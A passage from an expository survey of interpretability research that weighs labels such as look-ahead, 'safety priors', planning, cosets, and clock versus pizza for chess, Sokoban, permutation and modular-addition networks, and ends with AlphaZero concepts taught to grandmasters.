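In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force checkmate by sacrificing the queen. The queen move had a probability of 57 percent after the next-to-last layer but fell to 35.99 percent in the final output, just behind a harmless pawn move at 36.12 percent.

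| | Solved puzzles | Forgotten puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 23,601 | 8,648 |
| Median probability of the correct move, next-to-last layer | 46.9% | 26.2% |
| Median probability of the correct move, final output | 79.5% | 15.9% |
| Best accuracy of the probe for the third move | 90% | 79% |
| Network's average estimate of its winning chances before the move | 63.0% | 21.6% |
| Same estimate after the correct move | 88.6% | 75.6% |

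A middle layer could have produced the right move by accident. Early layers tend to favor captures, for example, and 77.9 percent of the forgotten solutions begin with one. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The effects were similar to those for solved puzzles but somewhat smaller. Patching the third move's square had an unusually large effect in 85.9 percent of the forgotten puzzles they could use for this test.

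To measure how often the correct move depended on look-ahead, they took 2,068 forgotten puzzles in which patching had revealed look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the next-to-last layer. Cutting the single weight in layer 12 removed the move from first place in 29.9 percent of them, compared with 9.8 percent when they cut the head's other 4,095 weights. Cutting the matching weight in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4 percent. These figures are lower bounds on how often the move depended on look-ahead, since the information can also travel by other routes. For the remaining puzzles, nobody has shown that the middle layers needed look-ahead to find the move.

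The mechanism that Jenner and colleagues found can therefore be active without deciding the move. Someone who knew only about that mechanism would predict the wrong move in thousands of positions. In the terms used for the grid agent, a network can use information, and perhaps follow a procedure, even when the label doesn't predict its behavior.

Sandmann and colleagues go further and write that the model "computes the correct tactical solution but does not use it." The network's estimates of its winning chances make this doubtful. A player who had worked out a forced win would consider the position won, but on forgotten puzzles the network's average estimate before the move is only 21.6 percent. Sandmann and colleagues reply that this estimate reflects the moves the network is likely to play. When they averaged the estimates after every legal move, weighted by the move's probability, they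 got a similar 23.0 percent. This explains the low estimate well, but it also means that the estimate clearly reflects the win only after the right move has been played. The evidence shows that the network has information about the right continuation and that this information supports the right first move. It does not show that the network has established that the move wins.

The word "forgotten" is also loaded. These are by definition puzzles where the late layers made the output worse, so studying them alone makes those layers look harmful. The same layers also correct the output on many other puzzles. By Sandmann and colleagues' figures, the next-to-last layer ranked the correct move first in 43.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles and 76.7 percent of the solved ones. The final layer therefore moved the correct move out of first place in about 3,800 puzzles and into first place in about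 5,500.

The network's failure on the forgotten puzzles doesn't seem to come from what training rewards. Leela's network learns to match the results of a search, and when the researchers ran that search on these puzzles, it put 93.1 percent of its weight on the correct move on average. The full engine also solves nearly all of them if it has time to search, so the label "it forgets the solution" refers only to the network.

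### Are the late layers playing safe?

Sandmann and colleagues propose that the late layers override the solutions because of "safety priors", habits of cautious play that work in ordinary games but fail in these puzzles. In 87.3 percent of the forgotten puzzles the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3 percent the network plays a quiet move instead. But safety is also a human concept, so this label needs the same scrutiny as "look-ahead".

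To measure what each layer favors, they used formulas from Stockfish 8, as McGrath and colleagues had done. For a concept *c*, such as the safety of one's own king, they calculated how much the concept would change on average if one drew a move from that layer's preferences:

preference = Σ *π*(*m*) [*c*(after move *m*) − *c*(now)]

Here *π*(*m*) is the layer's probability for move *m*. Early and middle layers favored threats against the opponent and attacks on the opponent's king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

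They then tried steering, which adds a fixed direction to the activations. For each concept, they calculated the direction that most increases the final output's preference for it, averaged over 10,000 ordinary positions. The best setting shifted every square's activations at the next-to-last layer by half their average length, to weaken the network's preference for reducing the opponent's threats. On 10,000 general puzzles, the steered network solved 519 it had previously missed and failed 129 it had previously solved. On the separate set of forgotten puzzles, it recovered 71.7 percent.

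Sandmann and colleagues chose the strength of the push on half the general puzzles and tested it on the other half. They did not use the forgotten set to choose it. Fifty random directions did much worse than the concept directions, but this is a fairly weak test, because the researchers had calculated the concept directions to change the output, while the random ones could easily miss anything that matters. Directions for Stockfish's other concepts are a fairer comparison. Many of them also beat the random ones, but those for the opponent's threats, one's own threats and the weakness of the opponent's king worked best.

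When they steered the activations at an early layer, about three quarters of the gain on recovered puzzles arose in the final layer. This fits the idea that steering weakens a late override instead of producing a better solution earlier. However, the best setting solved 34.4 percent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved without steering. Those puzzles had no earlier solution to restore, so steering must do more than weaken an override.

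One rival label is "prefers quiet moves". Of the forgotten solutions, 98.3 percent start with a capture, check or sacrifice, so pushing the network toward such moves could recover them without involving safety. The better a concept distinguished these moves from others, the better it tended to work for steering, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.37 on two measures. Three of the four safety concepts still worked better for steering than this relation predicted, so the quiet-move label probably isn't the whole explanation.

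Own king safety, the concept that sounds most like safety, was the exception, doing hardly better than the relation predicted and helping only in the last layers. The most effective concept, the opponent's threats, largely concerns pieces that the opponent could attack. The results might therefore fit "avoids leaving pieces where they can be taken" better than a general concern for safety. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that grouping the four concepts under safety was their own choice. They also count avoiding sacrifices, keeping material and preferring quiet moves as safe play. This definition is so broad that it includes several of the rival explanations, which makes the label hard to prove wrong.

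A better test would use puzzles for which these labels predict different results. For example, when the winning move is a check that puts no piece at risk, the late layers should reject it if "preference for quiet moves" is the right label, but not if "reluctance to risk pieces" is.

A single position tested on another Leela network, BT4, suggests a more specific kind of explanation. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a position where White could checkmate immediately with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 percent and gave a pawn capture a higher probability. When the researchers switched off a feature that detects White's own pawns, but only on g2, in front of White's king, the probability of the checkmate rose to 90.6 percent. Removing the pawn from the board had nearly the same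 effect.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the network gave too much weight to defensive considerations connected with that pawn. The pawn clearly matters, but their explanation of why is less certain. When they altered later steps in the proposed chain, the probabilities of the relevant moves changed by only about three or four percentage points, far less than the jump of more than 60 points they wanted to explain. The result is also hard to reconcile with a simple preference for safety, which should make the network more cautious when its king loses a defender. It shows that apparent caution can depend on one pawn, though one position in a different network can't refute the broader label.

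### Planning in Sokoban

The case for a human label is somewhat stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game for trying out moves. They counted an agent as planning only if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

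For each square, Bush and colleagues trained one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another to predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes trained on the raw board. Together, their predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network processes each position in several steps, so the researchers could watch the routes change. In one example, a longer route replaced a short one that wouldn't work. Other routes grew forward from a box or backward from a target. The researchers also report that they could steer the agent by editing these routes.

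The chess tests didn't show a plan being revised in this way, and revision is hard to explain if the network only recognizes finished patterns. Extra processing also helped in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), where giving this type of network the first position ten times before it moved improved its solve rate by 4.7 percent. A later version of *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) objects that Bush and colleagues evaluated their probes on simple levels, most of which don't need long-term planning. It tests similar probes on harder levels that a greedy strategy can't solve.

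### When an edit works for the wrong reason

Interventions are better evidence of use than probes, but they can mislead too. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described a problem now known as the subspace patching illusion. It can arise when an experimenter copies activations along just one direction instead of copying whole units. Suppose a network has an input *x* and three units:

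*A* = *x*,  *B* = 0,  *C* = *x*,  output = 2*B* + *C*

The input affects the output only through unit *C*. Unit *A* also varies with the input but has no effect on the output. Unit *B* would affect the output, but it is zero for every input. Let *x* be 1 in the original run and −1 in the altered run. Suppose the experimenter copies a value from the altered run into the original, along the direction that changes *A* and *B* equally. The sum *A* + *B* is 1 in the original run and −1 in the altered one, so the edit subtracts 1 from both *A* and *B*. This leaves *A* = 0, *B* = −1 and *C* = 1, and the output becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1.

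This exactly matches the output for the altered input, so the experimenter would probably conclude that the network uses this direction to carry *x*, although it doesn't in normal runs. The edit worked only because it gave *B* a value it never otherwise has. Copying *A* and *B* as whole units would have exposed the mistake, because *B* would have stayed at zero and the output would still have been 1.

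Jenner and colleagues copied all the activations for a square, so this form of the illusion doesn't affect their patching test. But they combined one square's activations from the altered run with those of the other 63 from the original, and that mixture may never occur in a real position. Steering is more vulnerable, because it adds the same direction to all 64 squares and may activate parts of the network that play no role in ordinary games. Bush and colleagues added a probe's direction to the activations, which carries a similar risk.

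To test the safety label, researchers could check whether the steering direction also affects play without such a large push, by measuring activations along it in solved and forgotten puzzles that require a sacrifice. If the network normally uses this direction to reject sacrifices, the two groups should differ along it before anyone intervenes. Swapping whole sets of activations between the groups should then also change which sacrifices the network plays.

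## One small network, three explanations

Researchers can check every possible input and every weight in a small network that multiplies permutations. They couldn't do this when testing look-ahead in chess, though they could change the chess network's activations. The permutation network has one hidden layer, with 128 neurons in the best-studied versions, and only 14,400 possible inputs. Three teams trained networks of this design on the same task and explained them in three different ways.

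### Permutations and cosets

A permutation rearranges a fixed number of items. For four items, 4 3 2 1 is the permutation that reverses their order, and 3 2 1 4 swaps the first and third places. Multiplying two permutations means applying the right-hand one first and then the left-hand one. The order matters, since swapping the first and third places and then reversing gives 4 1 2 3, while reversing first gives 2 3 4 1. Five items have 120 permutations. The network receives two of them and has to choose their product from the 120.

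Any permutation can be built from swaps of two items. There are many ways to build the same permutation, but they all use an even number of swaps or all use an odd number, and the permutation is called even or odd accordingly. The permutation 2 1 3 takes one swap, so it is odd, and 2 3 1 takes two, so it is even. As with adding even and odd numbers, the product of two permutations is even if both are even or both are odd, and odd otherwise.

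A subgroup is a set of permutations whose products always stay in the set. Six permutations of four items keep item 4 in last place. They form a subgroup because carrying out any two of them in turn still leaves item 4 last. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by the same permutation gives a coset. Following each of the six with a swap of the first and last places gives the six permutations with item 4 first. Doing the swap before each of them gives the six with item 1 last. The even permutations also form a subgroup, and its two cosets are the even permutations and the odd ones. Cosets therefore often correspond to simple facts about a permutation, such as "item 4 is first" or "it is odd".

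### The matrix account

A permutation can also be written as a matrix, a grid with a 1 in row *i* and column *k* if item *k* ends up in place *i*, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the product of the two permutations. Mathematicians call such a system of matrices a representation, and permutations have several. The sign representation assigns +1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones. For five items, the standard representation uses 4-by-4 matrices, which carry the same information as the 5-by-5 matrices with a redundant dimension removed.

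Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network works with these matrices. Writing *ρ*(*a*) for the matrix of permutation *a*, the procedure has three steps:

1. Look up *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*) for the two inputs.
2. Multiply them to get *ρ*(*ab*).
3. Score each candidate answer *c* by the trace (the sum of the diagonal) of *ρ*(*ab*)*ρ*(*c*⁻¹), where *c*⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes *c*.

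The trace is largest when *c* is the right answer, because then *c*⁻¹ undoes *ab*. In the standard representation, the trace is the number of items that end up where they started, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, and no wrong answer scores more than 2.

Chughtai and colleagues gave four kinds of evidence, mostly from one network:

- **Output scores.** The traces for the sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8 percent of the variation in the network's scores. Keeping only that part lowered the loss by 70 percent.
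- **Weights.** The weights that process the inputs could have used 120 dimensions but lay almost entirely within 17, the 16 for the entries of the standard matrices and one for the sign.
- **Hidden neurons.** Seven neurons tracked the sign, 119 tracked the standard representation, and two were never active. The researchers could reconstruct the matrix of the product from the activations almost perfectly.
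- **Deletions.** Removing the part of the activations that matched the product's standard matrix raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing parts that the account treats as noise did no harm and often helped.

This is more evidence than most labels in chess or Atari have, and it includes interventions. Chughtai and colleagues also found the same evidence in networks trained on six other groups (sets with a similar kind of multiplication). But they worked out how the neurons multiply matrices only for the sign representation, where each matrix is a single number.

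### The coset account

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with 128 networks for five items and 100 for six, and reached a different conclusion. Each hidden neuron adds a number *L*, which depends on the left permutation, to a number *R*, which depends on the right one. It then applies the ReLU rule, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

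activation = ReLU(*L* + *R*)

When they plotted these numbers for one neuron, they noticed that *L* took only a few values, and that all the permutations in a coset had nearly the same one. To see how common this was, they calculated for each neuron and each subgroup *H*

*C*(*H*) = (sum of the variances within each coset of *H*) ÷ (total variance)

This measure is zero if the neuron's value is constant on every coset. The group of permutations of five items has only 156 subgroups, so the team could try all of them. For over 99.2 percent of neurons, some subgroup gave a measure below 1, and for most of those it was below one millionth. Removing the neurons that didn't fit left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 five-item networks and lowered it to 98 or 99 percent in the other two.

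The simplest example is a neuron that helps determine whether the product is even or odd. Its *L* is +1 if the left permutation is even and −1 if it is odd. Its *R* has the opposite signs for the right permutation.

| Left | Right | *L* + *R* | ReLU | Absolute value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | even | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | even |
| even | odd | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | 2 | odd |
| odd | even | −1 − 1 = −2 | 0 | 2 | odd |
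| odd | odd | −1 + 1 = 0 | 0 | 0 | even |

The neuron is active only when the left permutation is even and the right one is odd. If it is active, the product must be odd, but if it is inactive, the product is still odd in one case out of three. That case is the third row, where ReLU turns −2 into zero. With the absolute value in place of ReLU, a single neuron would separate odd products from even ones perfectly. A ReLU network needs a second neuron with all the signs reversed, and every network had at least two neurons for this job.

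Other neurons follow the same plan with more cosets. One example checks whether the product puts item 5 in first place. Its *L* depends only on which place the left permutation fills the first place from, and its *R* only on where the right permutation puts item 5:

| Place | *L* if the left permutation fills first place from here | *R* if the right permutation puts item 5 here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
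| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

If the two places are the same, item 5 ends up first and the numbers cancel. Of the 25 combinations, 5 give zero, 10 give a positive sum and 10 give a negative one. So if the neuron is active, item 5 is not first, but if it is inactive, item 5 may or may not be first. There are 25 such facts, one for each item and place, and together they identify the product.

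### Evidence that fits both accounts

Stander and colleagues argue that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits cosets equally well. The output scores are the clearest case. Coset counting scores each candidate by how many items it has in the same place as the true product, which gives 5 for the right answer and at most 3 for a wrong one. The trace in the standard representation is this same count minus 1. Subtracting 1 from every score doesn't change which candidate scores highest, so no measurement of the scores could tell the two procedures apart.

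The reconstructed matrices have a similar explanation. The grid for a permutation is a list of coset facts, since each entry records whether a given item is in a given place. If the neurons compute those facts, a probe can recover the matrix from a weighted sum of their activations even if the network never multiplied such matrices, which is the usual problem with probes.

The team couldn't reproduce the rest of the results. Apart from the sign, they found no table of matrices in the weights and no evidence that the hidden layer multiplied them. They also found that neurons that concentrated on the same coset had very similar output weights, with an average correlation of 0.81, which the matrix account doesn't predict. The average was about zero for neurons whose subgroups were different but of the same type, such as "keeps item 1 in place" and "keeps item 2 in place". The network seems to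 group neurons by coset.

Stander and colleagues tested the coset account further by altering the networks and checking its predictions. Reversing the signs of both *L* and *R* should not hurt performance, because numbers that canceled before will still cancel. Reversing only one should ruin performance. Swapping the left and right weights should also ruin it, because the two sides sort permutations into different kinds of coset. Random noise that tends to raise the sums should do more damage than noise that tends to lower them, because it activates neurons that should be at zero. All four predictions were correct.

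But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, made the same changes to networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 53. Because 53 is prime, the group in this task has only trivial subgroups, so these networks can't be using cosets.

| Change to the network | Accuracy on permutations, Stander and colleagues | Accuracy on addition, Wu and colleagues |
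|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange left and right weights | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the left sign only | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change had an effect in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account and didn't, which is some evidence for it, but a network that uses a different procedure also passes the same tests.

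Replacing ReLU with the absolute value cut the loss in Stander and colleagues' networks from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, an effect they considered very strange on the matrix account. The absolute value seems to restore information that ReLU discards from the even-odd neuron, but none is missing if the network already has the partner neuron. With *x* for *L* + *R*, the pair originally produces ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) = |*x*|. After the change it produces |*x*| + |−*x*| = 2|*x*|, the same signal doubled.

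Wu and colleagues show that something similar happens across the whole network. ReLU(*x*) equals (*x* + |*x*|)/2, and the *x*/2 parts cancel when the network adds up its neurons' contributions. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value therefore roughly doubles the scores, and with them the right answer's lead. The larger lead lowers the loss of any network that is already nearly always right, whether or not it uses cosets.

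### What the coset account leaves open

Wu and colleagues also found a gap in the coset account. Many choices of *L* and *R* cancel in the right cases, but some would make a bad network, for instance because their sums are also close to zero in many of the wrong cases. The account also gives too little detail about the output weights. It describes the neurons correctly but doesn't explain why adding up their contributions gives the right answer.

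Their own account fills the gap. In its simplest form, the network assigns one number to each place, *a*₁ to *a*₅, and uses the same five numbers throughout. For each place *i* and item *k*, a neuron computes

ReLU(*a*ₚ − *a*_q)

Here the left permutation fills place *i* from place *p*, and the right permutation puts item *k* in place *q*. The neuron's output weights then lower the score of every candidate that has item *k* in place *i*, relative to the other candidates. The neuron in the last coset table is one of these, and its five numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

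We can now prove that the right answer wins. Every candidate has five items in five places, so exactly five of the 25 neurons can count against it. For the right answer, *p* and *q* are equal in all five, so it loses nothing. For a wrong answer, *p* and *q* differ in some of them. Across the five neurons, *p* and *q* each take every place once, so the differences *a*ₚ − *a*_q add up to zero. If the five numbers are all different, these differences can't all be zero, so at least one is positive and the wrong answer loses points.

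In the general version, the five numbers come from a fixed vector *a*, and the places become a set of vectors that the matrices *ρ* rearrange among themselves. Wu and colleagues call this a *ρ*-set. For four items it can be the corners of a tetrahedron. Each such set contributes

score(*z*) = −Σ *b*ᵀ*ρ*(*z*)*b*′ · ReLU[*b*ᵀ*ρ*(*x*)*a* − *a*ᵀ*ρ*(*y*)*b*′]

to the score of candidate *z* for inputs *x* and *y*, where *b* and *b*′ each run through the whole set.

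Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's *L* or *R* has this form exactly when it has both of the properties the earlier teams found, meaning that it is built from a single representation and is constant on cosets. Their account also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than another one whose matrices are the same size. The smallest *ρ*-set for the standard representation has 5 vectors, which requires 25 neurons, while the smallest for the other has 10 and requires 100. Chughtai and colleagues had expected the size of the matrices to matter, which would not explain this difference.

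Whether "it multiplies matrices" is false depends on what the phrase means. As a description of the steps, it seems wrong, because nothing in the circuit adds up products of matrix entries. One could defend a looser version, in which matrices for the inputs go in and the matrix for the product comes out. The claim about the output holds up, but the claim about the inputs is doubtful, because the left-hand weights in Wu and colleagues' circuit contain only *ρ*(*x*)*a*, the result of applying the matrix to one vector. This result has 4 numbers, whereas the full matrix has 16, which may be why Stander and colleagues found no table of matrices.

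### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used a method that Jason Gross and others had developed, known as compact proofs. The idea is that someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. Their program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and then does the following:

1. It builds an ideal network that follows the explanation exactly.
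2. It calculates the smallest lead that the right answer has over any other in the ideal network.
3. It calculates an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than that limit. The real network must get all of these right.

A bad explanation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. If the ideal network is unlike the real one, the limit in step 3 will be large and few inputs will pass. The explanation also has to save time compared with running the network on all 14,400 inputs. The *ρ*-set account does, because in the ideal network a candidate's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, so checking one input gives the lead for all of them.

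The team tried this on 100 networks. Running every input took an average of 2.20 seconds per network, while the proof based on *ρ*-sets took 0.75 seconds. That proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 percent of the networks and guaranteed nothing for about half. The proof based on cosets guaranteed 0 percent for every network, even though all the networks had neurons that were constant on cosets. The matrix account gave no useful guarantee either, because it leaves the ReLU step unexplained.

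Two faults break the argument that the right answer wins. In some networks, the five numbers weren't the same for all neurons, so the differences no longer had to add up to zero. In others, neurons for some combinations of place and item were missing. In the 55 percent of networks where the team found neither fault, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent. Wu and colleagues therefore claim to understand only about half of their networks, even though nearly all of the networks multiply permutations correctly.

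The 0 percent for cosets is weaker evidence than it looks. To build an ideal network, Wu and colleagues had to make choices that Stander and colleagues had left open. They assumed the worst in each case, and they admit that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic. A high guarantee is much harder to dismiss, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is the only one, since another description might lead to an equally short proof.

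### Clock and pizza

A similar dispute arose over networks that add numbers and give the remainder, as a clock does when 10 o'clock plus 3 hours makes 1 o'clock. This dispute depends even more on how much detail one uses to describe the network.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. The networks usually place the numbers from 0 to 58 around several circles, each in a different order. On one circle, a number *a* sits at the angle *wa*, where *w* is a multiple of 2π/59. Neel Nanda and others had already described a network that seemed to add the two angles, a procedure now known as the clock. Zhong and colleagues found another, which they called the pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers and works out which slice of the disc the midpoint falls in. The two procedures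 give a candidate answer *c* these scores:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| · cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Both scores are highest for the right answer, but the pizza score also shrinks when *a* and *b* are nearly opposite each other. On a 12-hour dial, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the center, although the sums are 8 and 10. A pizza network needs several circles so that numbers opposite each other on one are closer together on another.

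Zhong and colleagues therefore tested the two labels' differing predictions. In a network whose attention was fixed to treat all inputs equally, the scores depended on *a* − *b*. When the team kept only one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99 percent of the variation in the scores and the clock formula about 75 percent. A network with ordinary attention didn't show this dependence. As the team strengthened attention, the trained networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock. Two nearly identical networks seemed able to learn different algorithms for the same task.

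*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract procedure. The procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from several remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is the one number in both cosets. A prime modulus has no such cosets, but a neuron can still respond to a set of numbers that are close together on one of the circles, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Several overlapping sets then narrow down the answer. This also connects addition to the cosets that Stander and colleagues found in permutations, although McCracken and colleagues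 didn't test the many mathematical groups in between.

At this level, "clock" and "pizza" no longer conflict, but an abstract label can fit almost anything. The definition of an approximate coset doesn't limit how much of the circle it covers, so nearly any neuron with a single smooth peak would qualify. The account is more convincing where it makes predictions that could fail. It predicts that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks' circle counts matched this prediction well. For a modulus of 66, which does have exact cosets, the networks also tended to use them over approximate ones.

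Seven months later, an overlapping team went further. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the clock doesn't arise in practice at all. They looked at what enters the hidden neurons, which for each neuron is roughly a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*. If the two waves have the same shift *φ*, then

cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *φ*) = (cos *wa* + cos *wb*) cos *φ* − (sin *wa* + sin *wb*) sin *φ*

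The right-hand side depends only on the sum of the two numbers' positions on the circle, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. The shifts nearly always matched, in networks with and without ordinary attention. In a supposed clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released, two dimensions explained over 99 percent of the variation among the neurons for one circle, and the points filled a disc, as the pizza explanation predicts.

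If this is right, "clock" was a mislabel even as a close description, not just another way of describing the same thing. But Zhong and colleagues measured a difference in how the two networks' scores behave, which similar hidden neurons alone don't explain. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues suggest a possible reason in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024). They found that pizza networks also use circles with twice the usual frequency, which help when two numbers are nearly opposite. This makes their scores look more like the clock's, so the scores can be a poor guide to the procedure.

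Yip and colleagues also explain how the hidden layer of a pizza network gets from the midpoint to the answer, which earlier work had only checked by trying every input. When *a* and *b* aren't too far apart, the layer approximates this integral, up to a scaling factor:

∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)] cos(*wc* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), with *φ* running from −π to π

Each neuron contributes a thin rectangle under the curve, with its own value of *φ*, and the output weights add the rectangles up. This description is compatible with "pizza" because it supplies a step the label left out. It also let the team bound the layer's error without running all the inputs.

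### From 14,400 inputs to a large network

Most of what made progress possible here isn't available for a large network. Nobody can list every text that a language model might receive. Stander and colleagues could compare each neuron with every subgroup, and the theory of representations gave all three teams a complete set of components for breaking down any neuron's values. No such list exists for what a neuron in a language model might mean. The small network's task also had a definite right answer. A compact proof needs a precise property to prove, and it is often unclear what would count as a correct reply to a question. Even with 128 neurons, small differences between the real network and an ideal one can add up until the guarantee is worthless, and large networks have many more places where this can happen.

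The small network may make labeling look harder than it usually is, because permutations have so much mathematical structure that counting cosets and taking traces give the same scores. Everyday labels are rarely this closely related, and a researcher can often find an input for which "seeks the exit" and "goes right" predict different actions.

Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on addition, a check that would be easier to apply elsewhere than their proofs. Before taking a successful intervention as support for a label, a researcher can try it on a network where the label is known to be false. If the result is the same, the intervention hasn't separated the label from its rivals. The researcher needs a second network that does a comparable task in a different way, which may be hard to find, but doesn't need to check every input.

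## Teaching machine concepts to people and coining new words

The researchers who studied permutation networks could use an existing mathematical term, "coset". But a chess network may have learned concepts that nobody has a word for. In that case, every existing label will be at least slightly wrong, and it might be better to find out what the network has learned and then teach it to people.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZro*, tried to teach people concepts found in AlphaZero. They picture human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. The probes that McGrath and colleagues fitted to AlphaZero could find only concepts in the overlap, because people had chosen which concepts to test for. Schut and colleagues searched the machine's circle outside the overlap. They acknowledge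 that a program can also surpass people by calculating more, so AlphaZero's strength doesn't prove that this part contains anything.

Nobody knows how much human and machine concepts overlap. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, probed a chess transformer for six strategic concepts, such as control of the center. The probes' accuracy reached about 85 percent in early layers but fell to between 50 and 65 percent in deep ones. It also fell when probes fitted on ordinary chess were tested on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions. They conclude that the deeper layers drift toward "alien" representations. That conclusion is too strong, because the deeper layers may store familiar concepts in an unexpected form, as Othello-GPT did. The early layers are also close to the raw board, so high accuracy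 there is weak evidence that the network learned the concepts.

### Finding a concept before naming it

Schut and colleagues took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and a worse line from the same position, and assumed that some concept explained the preference. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that gives the preferred line the higher score at every step:

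*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻  for every step *t*

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the activations after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*ₜ⁻ is the activations after *t* moves of the rejected one. If the concept is something the preferred line avoids, the inequality is reversed. Among the directions that qualify, the method picks the one whose entries have the smallest total absolute value, which leaves most of them at zero. A direction of all zeros would satisfy the inequality as written, so a working version needs some margin. The team used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, hoping to find concepts that the program learned late.

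With 16,384 activations and only a few inequalities, some direction will nearly always fit by accident. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each candidate was teachable. They collected other positions, called prototypes, that satisfied the candidate's inequalities. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in these positions. They trained it to imitate the final version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

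The team also wanted concepts that were new to people. They ran positions from human games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and measured how well the main directions in each set of activations could reconstruct a candidate:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games

They kept a candidate only if this was positive for every number of directions they used. The filter removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, and fewer than 2 in 100 passed both stages.

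The novelty filter is the weaker of the two filters. The candidates came from AlphaZero's games, so one would expect those games to reconstruct them better than human games do. The filter also compares games rather than players' knowledge, and a grandmaster may understand an idea that seldom comes up in human play.

There is some evidence that the method can find directions the network uses. When the team pushed activations along directions for known human concepts, the network solved more puzzles of the matching type. But that test used concepts people had already labeled, so it doesn't show that the network uses the new ones.

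### Four grandmasters and 24 correct answers

The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) names the four people who took the final test: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. All four have held world titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them in words or told them which puzzles belonged together.

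| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The preprint gives the fourth player's final score as 44 percent, which would be 7 of 16. Either way, that player got one more puzzle right than before. Together, the players got 11 more answers right, 5 of them from the first player. Without that player, the total rises from 13 of 40 to 19 of 39, which could fairly easily be due to chance.

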